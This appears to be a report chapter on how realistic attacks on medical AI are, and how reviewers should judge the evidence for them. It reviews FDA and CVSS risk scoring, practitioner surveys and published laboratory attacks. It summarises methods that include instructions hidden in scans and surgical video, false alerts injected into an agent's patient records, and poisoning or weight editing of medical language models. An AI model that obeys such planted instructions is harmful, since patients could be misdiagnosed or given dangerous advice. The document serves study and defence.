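A worst-case attack can reveal how robust a model is, even if nobody could carry it out in a hospital. A model is robust on a scan if no alteration allowed by the threat model makes it wrong. If an attack succeeds on 60 scans out of 100, the model is robust on at most 40. The true number may be lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the rest. A proof that a model withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it also covers attackers who know less, provided they can make only the same changes.

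Weak tests have misled researchers before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got round seven. Some defences had only made gradients hard to calculate, so standard attacks failed even though the models still had the same weakness. Testing only against realistic attackers might not have revealed this.

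Relying on a model staying secret is also risky. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a configuration mistake exposed source code and passwords belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. An attacker could have used them to download information about the company's model. In another case, the email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in email headers. Researchers collected enough scores to train a copy, which they attacked instead of the original. A manufacturer that sells a device to hundreds of hospitals should expect somebody to eventually extract the model.

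Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they argue that companies have limited money and reasonably deal with common threats first. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more likely to appear.

Attacks tend to get cheaper over time. Once researchers have published a method, others can add it to free software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Eykholt and colleagues used for their experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers who don't compute gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. In 2022, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool to produce many varied attacks, not calculating an adversarial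 example. AI coding agents have since made such engineering much cheaper, so older estimates of attack costs are probably too high.

Cheaper software doesn't help an attacker much with physical access. Someone who can generate a perfect altered scan in seconds still has to get it into the hospital's archive. The prospect of easier attacks is therefore a better reason to relax assumptions about an attacker's knowledge and queries than about their access. The prospect also matters more for products with long lives, because an implant may stay in a patient for ten years and its threat model should still be reasonable at the end of that time.

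In a talk, Carlini (2021), who had helped break the seven defences, urged researchers to work on real systems and look for new assumptions that hold in practice. Researchers can do this and still test the worst case, as long as they don't present worst-case results as findings about real systems, or the reverse.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Authors often have good evidence for a modest claim but make a larger one. The table shows what they can reasonably conclude from each kind of evidence.

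| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on a research model | The model's robustness is no higher than the result | Whether anyone could get that access to a product |
| Black-box attack with a query count | Someone with that many queries and the same kind of output could fool the model | Whether the real system allows this |
| Attack on a complete, deployed system | The attack works on that version and set-up, given the stated access | How an attacker would get the access, and whether other products are vulnerable |
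| Confirmed real-world attack | At least one attacker had the means and a reason | How common such attacks are |
| Search for real attacks that finds none | Attacks are rare, or people don't recognise or report them | Whether attacks will remain rare |

Surveys can add what practitioners expect attackers to do, though practitioners may be wrong.

A white-box study of a public chest X-ray model can be excellent research without showing that hospitals are in danger. It could support the claims that the model is easy to fool and that products with a similar design need testing. A claim that criminals could exploit a particular product would require testing that product and explaining how an attacker would reach it.

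A threat model can also assume too weak an attacker to support the claim. If the developer of a diagnostic tool claims it is secure because a black-box attack failed after 100 queries, a reviewer should ask whether the attack would still fail after 10,000 queries, or if the attacker had a copy of the model.

### How the FDA weighs a device flaw

The US Food and Drug Administration has to decide which security flaws in medical devices need urgent action. Its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers consider how likely someone is to exploit a flaw, how an exploit would affect the device's safety and essential functions, and how badly it could hurt patients. A Cybernet blog post describes this assessment as a matrix that plots exploitability against the severity of patient harm.

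The manufacturer uses the matrix to decide whether the risk is "controlled" or "uncontrolled". A controlled risk is low enough to accept. Manufacturers can generally fix flaws that pose a controlled risk in routine updates without reporting them to the FDA. They must notify the FDA when they correct a flaw that may pose a risk to health.

A manufacturer can sometimes bring a risk under control before it has a patch. In the FDA's example, someone could interfere with a device through the hospital network, but the device also works safely without the network, so the manufacturer can tell hospitals to block that connection. Warning customers without giving them a way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level counts as an incomplete remedy.

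Severity matters as much as exploitability in this test. A flaw that almost anyone could exploit might be acceptable if the worst result were a repeated measurement, while a flaw that is difficult to exploit could need urgent attention if it could cause a death. Reviewers of attack papers could use the same approach, since they need to know how much harm an attack could do as well as how easy it is.

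The test has two important gaps for safety-critical AI. The FDA counts only physical injury or damage to health, including death, as patient harm. An attack that reveals someone's diagnosis or neural recordings doesn't count, although privacy laws may apply. The guidance also doesn't cover investigational devices, such as brain-computer interfaces still in clinical trials, although their manufacturers may follow it voluntarily.

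The FDA has separate guidance for manufacturers seeking permission to sell a device. The latest revision, from February 2026, treats cybersecurity as part of a manufacturer's quality management, from design to monitoring after sale, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

### Scoring a flaw in a medical device

To help manufacturers judge exploitability, the FDA points them to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates security flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS was designed for ordinary office computer systems, so its scores give little information about patients. The FDA therefore paid MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to write questions for applying CVSS to medical devices. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019) sets out these questions. According to MITRE, the FDA approved the rubric as a development tool in October 2020.

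The first questions are about how an attacker reaches the device. If the attack uses ordinary internet protocols, the analyst chooses "network", the most serious category, even if the attacker must already be inside the hospital's network. A wireless attack counts as "adjacent" if it works across a building and "local" if it works only within about ten feet. An attack that requires touching the device counts as "physical". Later questions cover factors such as how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs.

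Under the rubric, the analyst should consider a separate safety analysis if an answer suggests that patients could be hurt. Coley and Chase recommend that a group do the scoring, with members who understand security, the device's engineering, the effects on patients' health, how hospitals use the device and how it connects to other systems.

A high score doesn't prove that an attack is realistic. When the analyst doesn't know an answer, the rubric defaults to the worst case, so a high score may partly reflect missing information. The basic score also doesn't account for firewalls or locked doors, which the analyst considers in a later part. Finally, the analyst scores each flaw separately, so if an attacker must break into the hospital's network before using a flaw, the difficulty of the break-in doesn't lower that flaw's score.

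CVSS also has no field for the number of queries an attack takes or for its success rate, which both matter for attacks on AI. It does have a field for how mature the available attack code is, so publishing a working proof of concept can raise a flaw's score even though the device hasn't changed.

### An invented example: a chest X-ray tool

A hospital might use an AI tool to sort chest X-rays. If the tool detects signs of a collapsed lung, it moves the image to the front of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist eventually reads every image, so fooling the tool would delay a diagnosis but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

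Researchers report that tiny pixel changes can make the tool overlook a collapsed lung. Their black-box attack needs 5,000 queries for each image, and the tool maker's public demonstration website accepts 20 uploads a day. The researchers' paper says that "an attacker" could endanger patients, so a reviewer asks which attacker they mean.

| | Patient | Outsider | Insider who can edit the image archive |
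|---|---|---|---|
| Can change | Their posture and what they wear | Files uploaded to the demonstration website | Any image in the archive |
| Knows | Almost nothing about the tool | The website's answers | How the hospital uses the tool |
| Queries | One per X-ray, usually without seeing the answer | 20 a day | Possibly many, but staff may notice |
| Cheaper option | Refuse the X-ray or misreport symptoms | None that affects the hospital's images without further access | Swap or delete the image |

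The patient can't carry out the paper's attack because they have no way to change individual pixels. They also have little reason to hide their own collapsed lung. A patient is more likely to want to be seen sooner, and exaggerating their symptoms would be easier than fooling the software.

The outsider would need 250 days to make 5,000 queries at the upload limit of 20 a day. They would also need the patient's X-ray to start with, and a radiologist would have read it long before the queries were done. They would then have to get the altered image into the hospital's archive.

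The upload limit protects the hospital only against this version of the attack. Someone with 250 accounts could finish in a day if the website limited each account separately. An attacker who trained a similar model at home might need no queries at all. If one pattern of changes worked on every X-ray, an attacker would need to spend the 250 days only once. The researchers and the maker should both test these possibilities before making claims about whether outsiders are a threat.

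Of the three, only the insider can already put an altered image where it would do harm. But with the same access they could replace the X-ray with a healthy person's, which takes no queries and could fool the radiologist as well as the tool. To justify the more complicated attack, the researchers would have to show that it has some advantage. For example, an altered image might be harder to detect, because a radiologist could notice that a swapped image didn't match the patient's earlier scans. But the altered image would still show the collapsed lung when the radiologist reached it.

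Under the FDA's test, severity could be high in all three cases, because a delay in treating a collapsed lung can be fatal. Exploitability is very low for the patient and low for the outsider, unless one of the faster methods works and the outsider can also get into the archive. For the insider, exploitability depends on how many people can edit the archive and whether anyone would notice a change.

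Coley and Chase tell analysts to score the underlying flaw and pay less attention to the particular attack. For the insider, the main flaw is that someone can change a stored X-ray without the hospital noticing. Making the AI tool more robust would not stop the insider from swapping images. The researchers should therefore report their findings to the archive's maker as well as the tool's maker. They should also revise the paper's main claim to be that the tool is easily fooled by anyone who can already alter the hospital's images.

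## Surveys of practitioners on which attacks are realistic

Whether an insider could alter a stored X-ray unnoticed depends on how hospitals work, which security researchers may not know. Hospital staff could tell them some of it, and the people who build AI systems know how much access outsiders get. Surveys of both groups can help a reviewer judge whether a threat model is realistic, if the respondents were in a position to know the answers.

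### What healthcare workers think attackers can do

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 106 healthcare workers in the US for *SoK*, their review of security research on healthcare AI, which they have since updated. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents rated eight scenarios from 1 (extremely unrealistic) to 7 (extremely realistic). They also rated how feasible it would be for seven types of attacker to gain five capabilities on their own, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). The average feasibility ratings were:

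| Attacker | Alter training data | Reach the model's internals | Alter input data | Obtain the AI's recommendations | See its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 4.93 | 3.90 |
| Healthcare practitioner | 4.78 | 3.25 | 4.58 | 5.65 | 5.09 |
| Cloud provider | 4.92 | 4.69 | 4.53 | 4.75 | 4.82 |
| Healthcare organisation | 4.16 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 5.02 | 4.69 |
| Healthcare researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 | 4.34 | 5.13 | 5.18 |
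| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.44 | 4.09 |
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 | 4.94 | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.88 |

Respondents thought patients would find it hard to alter the data an AI system receives (2.40) and cybercriminals would find it much easier (5.18). Chang and colleagues conclude that threat models should focus on attackers who already have access to systems or data.

Some of the ratings are odd, though. Respondents thought cybercriminals were more able to reach a model's internals than the cloud companies that may host it, and more able to alter input data than the staff who enter much of it. They may have been rating how likely each group was to misbehave. The word "cybercriminal" also suggests someone skilled at breaking into computers, so respondents may not have considered how hard the break-in would be.

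Whether the low rating for patients is accurate depends on the system, but the survey question covered both scans and chatbots. A patient can hardly change a stored scan but can type anything into a medical chatbot. Chang and colleagues cite a March 2026 news report about researchers who used fairly simple jailbreaks to get harmful prescribing advice from a medical AI.

Respondents found four scenarios especially realistic: cloud companies looking at patient data improperly, insurers manipulating an AI's predictions, rival companies attacking a competitor's system, and criminals disrupting AI with malware. None of the eight scenarios mentioned adversarial examples or poisoned training data, and one of them, billing insurers for services that patients never received, doesn't require AI. The survey therefore can't show whether healthcare workers would find the attacks in a typical research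 paper realistic.

### The systems researchers attack and the systems staff use

Chang and colleagues also collected 109 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI, each with an attack or defence tested on healthcare data. About 39% covered adversarial examples, and 36% diagnosis from images. Only about 7% covered attacks on availability, and 2% systems that predict a person's risk of disease.

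The survey respondents had mostly encountered AI in electronic health records (64.2%) and administrative work such as scheduling and billing (47.2%). Relatively few had encountered it in medical imaging.

This doesn't mean that researchers are attacking the wrong systems. Only 13 of the 106 respondents were physicians, and the questionnaire didn't ask about their specialty, so few or none may have been radiologists. Nurses were the largest group, with 26 people, but an AI tool that reads scans can harm patients whose nurses never see it. Chang and colleagues also cite 521 AI products that the FDA had cleared for radiology, compared with 102 for cardiology, so there are many imaging products to attack.

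Researchers also choose targets based on what data they can get. Patient records are mostly private, and Chang and colleagues note that researchers have to work with public datasets. The survey is a good reason to study AI in records and administration more, but a weak reason to study imaging less.

### Three experiments and their assumptions

Chang and colleagues ran three attacks of their own, which fit the survey answers to different degrees.

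The first was on a model that answers questions about medical images. With access to the model's internals (white-box access), the researchers made changes too small to notice and tried to get a particular wrong answer to each of 900 questions. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 41.7% on MRI scans, from 72.7% to 32.7% on CT scans and from 70.0% to 16.7% on X-rays. In their illustration, the model calls an X-ray an MRI scan, an error that a doctor would easily notice. Respondents rated white-box access the least feasible capability for five of the seven attackers. The attack is also another adversarial example against images, a type of attack that the researchers had found to be overrepresented.

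The second experiment was closer to respondents' daily work. An AI agent carried out tasks using simulated patient records, and the researchers hid a prompt injection in the data it retrieved. They disguised it as a clinical alert or a doctor's message instructing the agent to order a drug. Three of the five OpenAI models they tested, all now fairly old, completed far fewer of their tasks as a result. GPT-5.1 resisted the false alert better than the false message. The researchers put the text straight into the record server's replies, so they didn't test how an attacker would get it there. But someone who can add a note to a patient's record may not be allowed to prescribe, so this attack could let them do something they couldn't do more simply.

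In the third experiment, the researchers attacked federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without handing over their patients' data. Each hospital sends a central server only its updates to the model. The researchers acted as a dishonest server operator who had added two layers to the model. From one participant's updates, they reconstructed 308 of its 400 chest X-rays and, in a separate test, 239 of 400 brain scans. This attack fits the survey, whose respondents found it realistic that a cloud company would misuse patient data. However, Chang and colleagues say that researchers usually assume such a company follows the agreed procedure and only tries to learn from what it receives. An operator who changes the model takes a bigger risk, because a hospital that inspected the model might notice.

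### How much access companies allow

Nurses and pharmacists are unlikely to know how many queries a model accepts, but its developers should. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They found respondents through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and didn't pay them. About 15% worked for healthcare companies, but the paper doesn't give separate results for them.

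Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what outsiders could see or do with their systems, then compared the answers with the assumptions in research on six types of attack: poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples, model extraction, membership inference, and inferring general properties of the training data. Each type of attack was possible against some of the respondents' systems.

Of the common assumptions about attackers, the most realistic was that an outsider could send inputs and see the results. Of the respondents, 32.8% allowed this without giving access to the training data or the model's internals, and another 25.1% allowed no outside access at all. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one.

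Researchers assumed that attackers control more training data than is realistic. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker controlled 10–30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of respondents gave outsiders access to their training data, though others used data from public sources that an attacker might have altered. To estimate how much an attacker could change, Grosse and colleagues asked what share of the data was public. 
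None of it was public for 30.3% of respondents, and less than 10% was public for another 20.4%.

Even these figures probably overstate what an attacker could do, because a company may take half its images from the internet, but no one person can change all of those images. The questionnaire had no option between 15% and 25%, so the researchers had to estimate how many respondents fell in the range that most papers assume.

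Attackers may find it easier to plant a backdoor in a model that others build on. In the survey, 48.1% of respondents took a model someone else had trained and trained it further on their own data. A backdoor in the original model could reach them without anyone tampering with that data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied this situation.

The next table compares the number of queries that published attacks needed with the number that respondents allowed outsiders over a model's whole life.

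| Queries | Black-box evasion papers | Model extraction papers | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most of the evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of respondents set. This figure understates how realistic the attacks are, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more. The higher categories add up to about 24% of respondents. Researchers can make a threat model considerably more realistic by finding an attack that needs fewer queries, since one that needs only a handful could work on the systems of up to 44% of respondents.

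Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much respondents knew about security and how much access they gave outsiders. Companies may have limited outsiders' access for business reasons, and might relax those limits for business reasons too.

The figures also cover only outsiders. The questionnaire had a separate answer for access under some form of control, which could include employees and clients. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a client, so the survey provides little information about what its staff could do. The survey also doesn't cover prompt injection, and the researchers left out people whose only work with AI was using services like ChatGPT.

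### Clinicians, device makers and BCI users

Later surveys have done little to update these results. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. Such a small sample offers only a hint, but it suggests that results depend on which profession researchers ask.

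Clinicians may be better at judging how much harm an attack would do than how likely it is, because they know what a false reading could do to a patient but may have no idea how hard it would be to falsify one. Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed 12 clinicians in the US and surveyed 303 in the US, the UK and Canada for *An Investigation of Clinicians' Perceptions of Impact & Likelihood of Security Failures*. These clinicians thought breaches of confidentiality were the most likely security failure, but considered integrity failures, such as altered values, catastrophic. Asking about likelihood and harm separately suits medical devices because the FDA's test requires both.

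Hospital security staff could say more about how likely attacks are, but Chang and colleagues' sample included only one healthcare IT administrator. The Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS) surveyed 273 healthcare cybersecurity professionals, half of whom worked for healthcare providers. According to HealthExec's *HIMSS survey report*, almost a third of organisations let staff use AI without formal restrictions, and only 16% banned it. Respondents are more likely to be right about their own workplace than about what criminals might do. Their answers suggest that an attack paper could reasonably assume that staff in many hospitals use AI tools without asking the security team.

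Device makers are harder to study because they won't share their designs, so Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) used a fictional insulin pump, surgical robot and DNA sequencer in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*. Each of 12 medical-device security experts looked for threats to two of the three devices. The experts moved between approaches rather than working through a standard list. Some traced how people would use the device, and the experts also considered the different ways a hospital or patient might set it up. The interviews weren't about AI in particular and can't show how common any opinion is, but the detailed examples gave the experts much more to reason about than a question about "cybercriminals" would have.

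Nobody appears to have asked BCI users which attacks they find realistic. The closest evidence comes from *Older Adults and Brain-Computer Interface* (2021), a report on small workshops where older people discussed controlling their homes with a BCI. It lists hacking among the threats, but the participants were only potential users. Williams, Layard Horsfall and colleagues (2022), in *Neurosurgical Team Acceptability of Brain–Computer Interfaces*, surveyed surgeons, anaesthetists and operating-room nurses about their attitudes to implanted BCIs. *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects*, a review of research on patients with cochlear, glaucoma and heart implants, found no study of whether these patients were aware of security problems with their devices.

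### From opinion to evidence

Practitioners may not know the attacks they are asked to judge. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* describes an earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners called security important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named. Such practitioners may rate an attack as unrealistic only because it is new to them.

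Practitioners may have experienced an attack without realising it. An AI scan reader that misses a tumour because of an attack looks much like one that has made an ordinary mistake. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale of 1 to 100, but the answers centred on 50 and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. Chang and colleagues invited respondents to describe security incidents but don't report the responses. Their survey is therefore evidence of what healthcare workers believe, but doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

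Opinions about which attacks are realistic can also come from attack papers. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,514 Reddit posts that raised such concerns. The main concern was human oversight in 31.6% of posts and security vulnerabilities in only about 7%. Some of the security discussions were about published research on prompt injection. If people learn about an attack from a paper and then say in a survey that it is realistic, their answers don't independently support the paper.

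Reviewers can put more weight on answers about things respondents deal with themselves. An AI developer's statement that outsiders can make 50 queries is fairly good evidence about that system in that year. A nurse's account of who checks an AI's output is good evidence about that ward. Neither answer is enough to reject a paper, since an attack that fails on most systems can still work on the one a hospital has bought.

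Authors who want to support a threat model with a survey should ask about the model's specific assumptions. For the chest X-ray tool, they could ask the people who run hospital image archives how many accounts can replace an image, whether the system records each change, and who reads those records. A reviewer would learn more about the insider attack from 20 such people than from the feasibility ratings of 1,000 healthcare workers who have never used such an archive.

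## Laboratory attacks on medical AI

Researchers usually test attacks on medical AI outside hospitals, using public scans or patient notes and either a research model or a general-purpose chatbot. They measure how often the attack produces a wrong answer. The error rates can be alarming, but they don't show how an attacker would get access to a patient's data or whether a doctor would notice the mistake.

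### The first warnings

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a short article published in *Science* in March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues warned doctors and policymakers about adversarial examples. In an earlier technical paper, they had fooled research models for detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. The *Science* article was mostly about who would have a motive for such attacks, mainly people already inside the healthcare system, such as a doctor who alters an image so that an insurer's software approves a payment.

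A doctor who carries out this attack doesn't have to break into a system, because sending the image is part of the job. Finlayson and colleagues suggested recording a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, so that any later change could be detected. The fingerprint would also reveal if one image had been swapped for another, which a more robust model would not detect.

Later that year, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues presented *CT-GAN* at USENIX Security. Their software adds or removes signs of lung cancer in CT scans, and they tested it on three radiologists. Unaware of the tampering, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found none in 94% of those with tumours removed. After the researchers explained the attack, the radiologists still got 60% and 87% wrong, respectively. The attack also fooled a lung-cancer screening model every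 time.

With a hospital's permission, the researchers also placed a small device in its radiology department and showed that they could intercept and alter scans on the internal network. The study was small, with one hospital and three radiologists, but it covered most of the steps an attacker would need to cause a wrong diagnosis. The researchers put their code and a set of tampered scans online, which can help both people who build detectors and people who want to copy the attack.

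CT-GAN changes what a scan shows, so it deceives both doctors and software, while an adversarial example deceives only software. An attacker who can edit a scan and wants to hurt the patient would therefore usually do better to change what it shows. An adversarial example makes more sense if no doctor will look at the scan, or if the attacker wants the doctor to see the truth, as in the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described.

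### Altered scans in 2026

Researchers have recently tried to make adversarial examples look more like ordinary medical images. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to rebuild each X-ray and adjusted the generator's text input until a classifier gave the wrong answer. The method uses the classifier's gradients, so an attacker would need white-box access. They attacked three research classifiers and no commercial product.

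Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the attack lowered the three models' AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.39, from 0.76 to 0.56, and from 0.68 to 0.40. When the models tested for many diseases at once, their AUROCs fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

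Simple defences helped little. JPEG compression, which disrupts many adversarial examples, raised one model's score only from 0.44 to 0.46. Retraining the model on data that included altered images raised the score to 0.54, still far below the original 0.80.

The researchers also checked whether the altered X-rays still showed the same disease, apparently with a single clinician. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the atelectasis test but only 73.8% in the test with many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, and a model that changed its answer might have been right, so these images are poor evidence that the software fails where a doctor would not.

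A reviewer should also ask how the classifiers did on X-rays that the generator had rebuilt without trying to fool them. Pal and colleagues don't report this. The generator rebuilds the whole X-ray, which alone could confuse a classifier trained on originals, so without this control it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the attack.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, assumed an attacker with less knowledge. The attacker alters an image using freely available models and relies on it also working on a target model whose internals are secret. The changes are confined to the background, away from the diseased area, and draw the target's attention to the background. The researchers used 1,000 public medical images and six target models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

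Another AI model scored, from 0 to 1, how far each attack had shifted the diagnosis. On chest X-rays, the average score ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, with GPT-5 at 0.46 and Gemini at 0.43. These scores don't measure the share of patients whom the model would misdiagnose, because an answer can differ a lot from the original without being dangerous, and the original may have been wrong too.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts, but their test gives weak support for this. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated how well the altered images matched the originals. The average rating was 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant noticeable changes that left the image readable and 5 meant no visible difference. The attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, which is twice the usual limit. The test was stricter than normal practice in one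 way, because the interns could compare each image with its original and a radiologist normally can't. However, the researchers didn't show the images to doctors who weren't expecting an attack.

The results also need checking. The text gives 0.225 as the best score any rival method achieved against GPT-5 on a combined measure of success and image quality, but the results table lists rivals at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.33. Two sets of ultrasound results are labelled "predicted", so a reviewer should ask whether the researchers measured them.

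Under the threat model, the attacker can change both the doctor's question and the image. Someone with that much access could type a misleading instruction instead of calculating changes to the pixels.

### Text hidden in images and video

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this simpler method in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides, and asked four commercial models to describe them. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, either in the typed request, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before. A physician scored every answer.

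| Model | Lesions missed with no attack | Lesions missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The scoring was fairly strict. The physician counted an attack as a failure if the model's output mentioned that a lesion was being ignored as instructed, because this would have warned the reader.

The researchers report 594 attacks on the same 18 images, so the results are better evidence of how reliably the attack works on those images than of how well it would work on new ones. Every patient had cancer, so the study also can't show whether an attack could make a model report a tumour that isn't there.

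Clusmann and colleagues say that the hidden instructions are not obvious to people. They made some of the text tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, but they didn't test whether a radiologist would spot it. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed instructions in faint text about as readily as in clear text, but Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of lesions with faint text, fewer than with no attack, so it apparently couldn't read the instruction or didn't follow it.

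The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only access to the image or the request before it reaches the model. Proposed routes include an outside imaging centre whose scans arrive on a disc and a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer. Both are more believable than white-box access. Hiding text in the image is easier than replacing the whole image, but it leaves the cancer visible to anyone who looks.

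Text can also get into medical images by accident, so a hospital might encounter this weakness without being attacked. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) treats pen marks on real pathology slides as incidental prompt injections.

Some of the same researchers later tested surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about 100 short clips, such as whether a clip showed bleeding, a polyp or a sponge left in the abdomen. They either added a false statement to the question or put a false label on the video, made to look like the output of another detection system. The table shows the share of correct answers.

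| Model | No attack | False statement in the question | False label throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

A false label in only the last frame reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65% to 39%. False labels could make models miss bleeding or report it when there was none. On ten clips with no bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% without an attack to 3% when the label indicated bleeding.

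To answer the objection that a surgical team would notice a false label, the researchers disguised the label as a routine equipment reading. On clips with bleeding, this cut o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 100% to 93%. The researchers didn't show the disguised labels to surgeons. A surgeon watching the same screen would see the bleeding whatever the model reported. A missed polyp or forgotten sponge seems a more serious risk, since the surgeon may have missed it too.

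It is also debatable how much of this is a security flaw. There is some reason to rely on the words "no bleeding detected" when they appear on what looks like a hospital system's display, and a junior doctor might do the same. The models erred by following the label when the video plainly contradicted it.

Chatbots that give patients medical advice can also be attacked. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Prompt injection succeeded in 94.4% of the trials that used it, and in 91.7% of the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide in pregnancy. A patient at home may have no doctor to catch the error, so a wrong answer could cause harm more directly than in a radiology department. But the conversations were simulated,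 and a real attacker would still need a way to tamper with the conversation between the patient and the model.

### Corrupted medical language models

An attacker can also try to corrupt the model itself instead of altering its inputs. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated someone who posts medical misinformation online and waits for AI developers to collect it. They inserted false articles into a copy of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and trained their own language models on the result.

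Replacing 0.001% of the training text was enough to make the models give harmful medical answers more often. In one experiment this took 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the problem. The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

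This threat model assumes unusually little of the attacker, who needs no access to any company or hospital. Its weakest point is the step the researchers simulated, in which a developer collects the false pages and fails to filter them out. According to the study's supplementary material, most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from the research archive PubMed, where planting a false article is harder than on an ordinary website. The models were also much smaller than those people use for medical advice.

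The attacker has far more control in Yang, Jin and colleagues' *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025). The researchers gave language models notes on about 200 real patients and asked for advice on vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. In one attack, they added hidden instructions to give bad advice. In the other, they trained the model further on examples of bad advice.

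Malicious instructions cut the share of patients to whom GPT-4 recommended a COVID-19 vaccine from 100% to 4%, and raised the share for whom it suggested a dangerous drug combination from 0.5% to 81%. Training on bad examples had a similar effect. GPT-4o, for instance, recommended the vaccine to 20% of patients and a dangerous combination to 60%. As in the study by Alber and colleagues, the corrupted models did about as well on standard medical tests as models trained on good examples.

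Some models performed poorly even without an attack. Before any tampering, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients. Training on good examples raised this to 87%. For a hospital using the original model, the low recommendation rate would have been a more urgent problem than poisoning.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much poison an attacker needs because they measured different outcomes. Alber and colleagues looked for any increase in harmful answers, whereas Yang and colleagues wanted the model to give particular bad advice reliably. Yang and colleagues found that advice on CT scans and X-rays kept getting worse until bad examples made up about 75% of the additional training data. Their attacker prepares a whole model and passes it off as a good one, so they can use as many bad examples as they like.

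Such an attacker could also edit the model directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports planting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The researchers confirmed the effect with 1,025 false facts, and the model still performed well on other medical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model from an unknown source can't rule out either kind of tampering by testing the model's general knowledge.

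### What the referees asked

*Nature Communications* published the referees' reports on Yang and colleagues' paper under the manuscript's original title, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*. The reports give a rare view of how referees judge whether an attack on medical AI is realistic.

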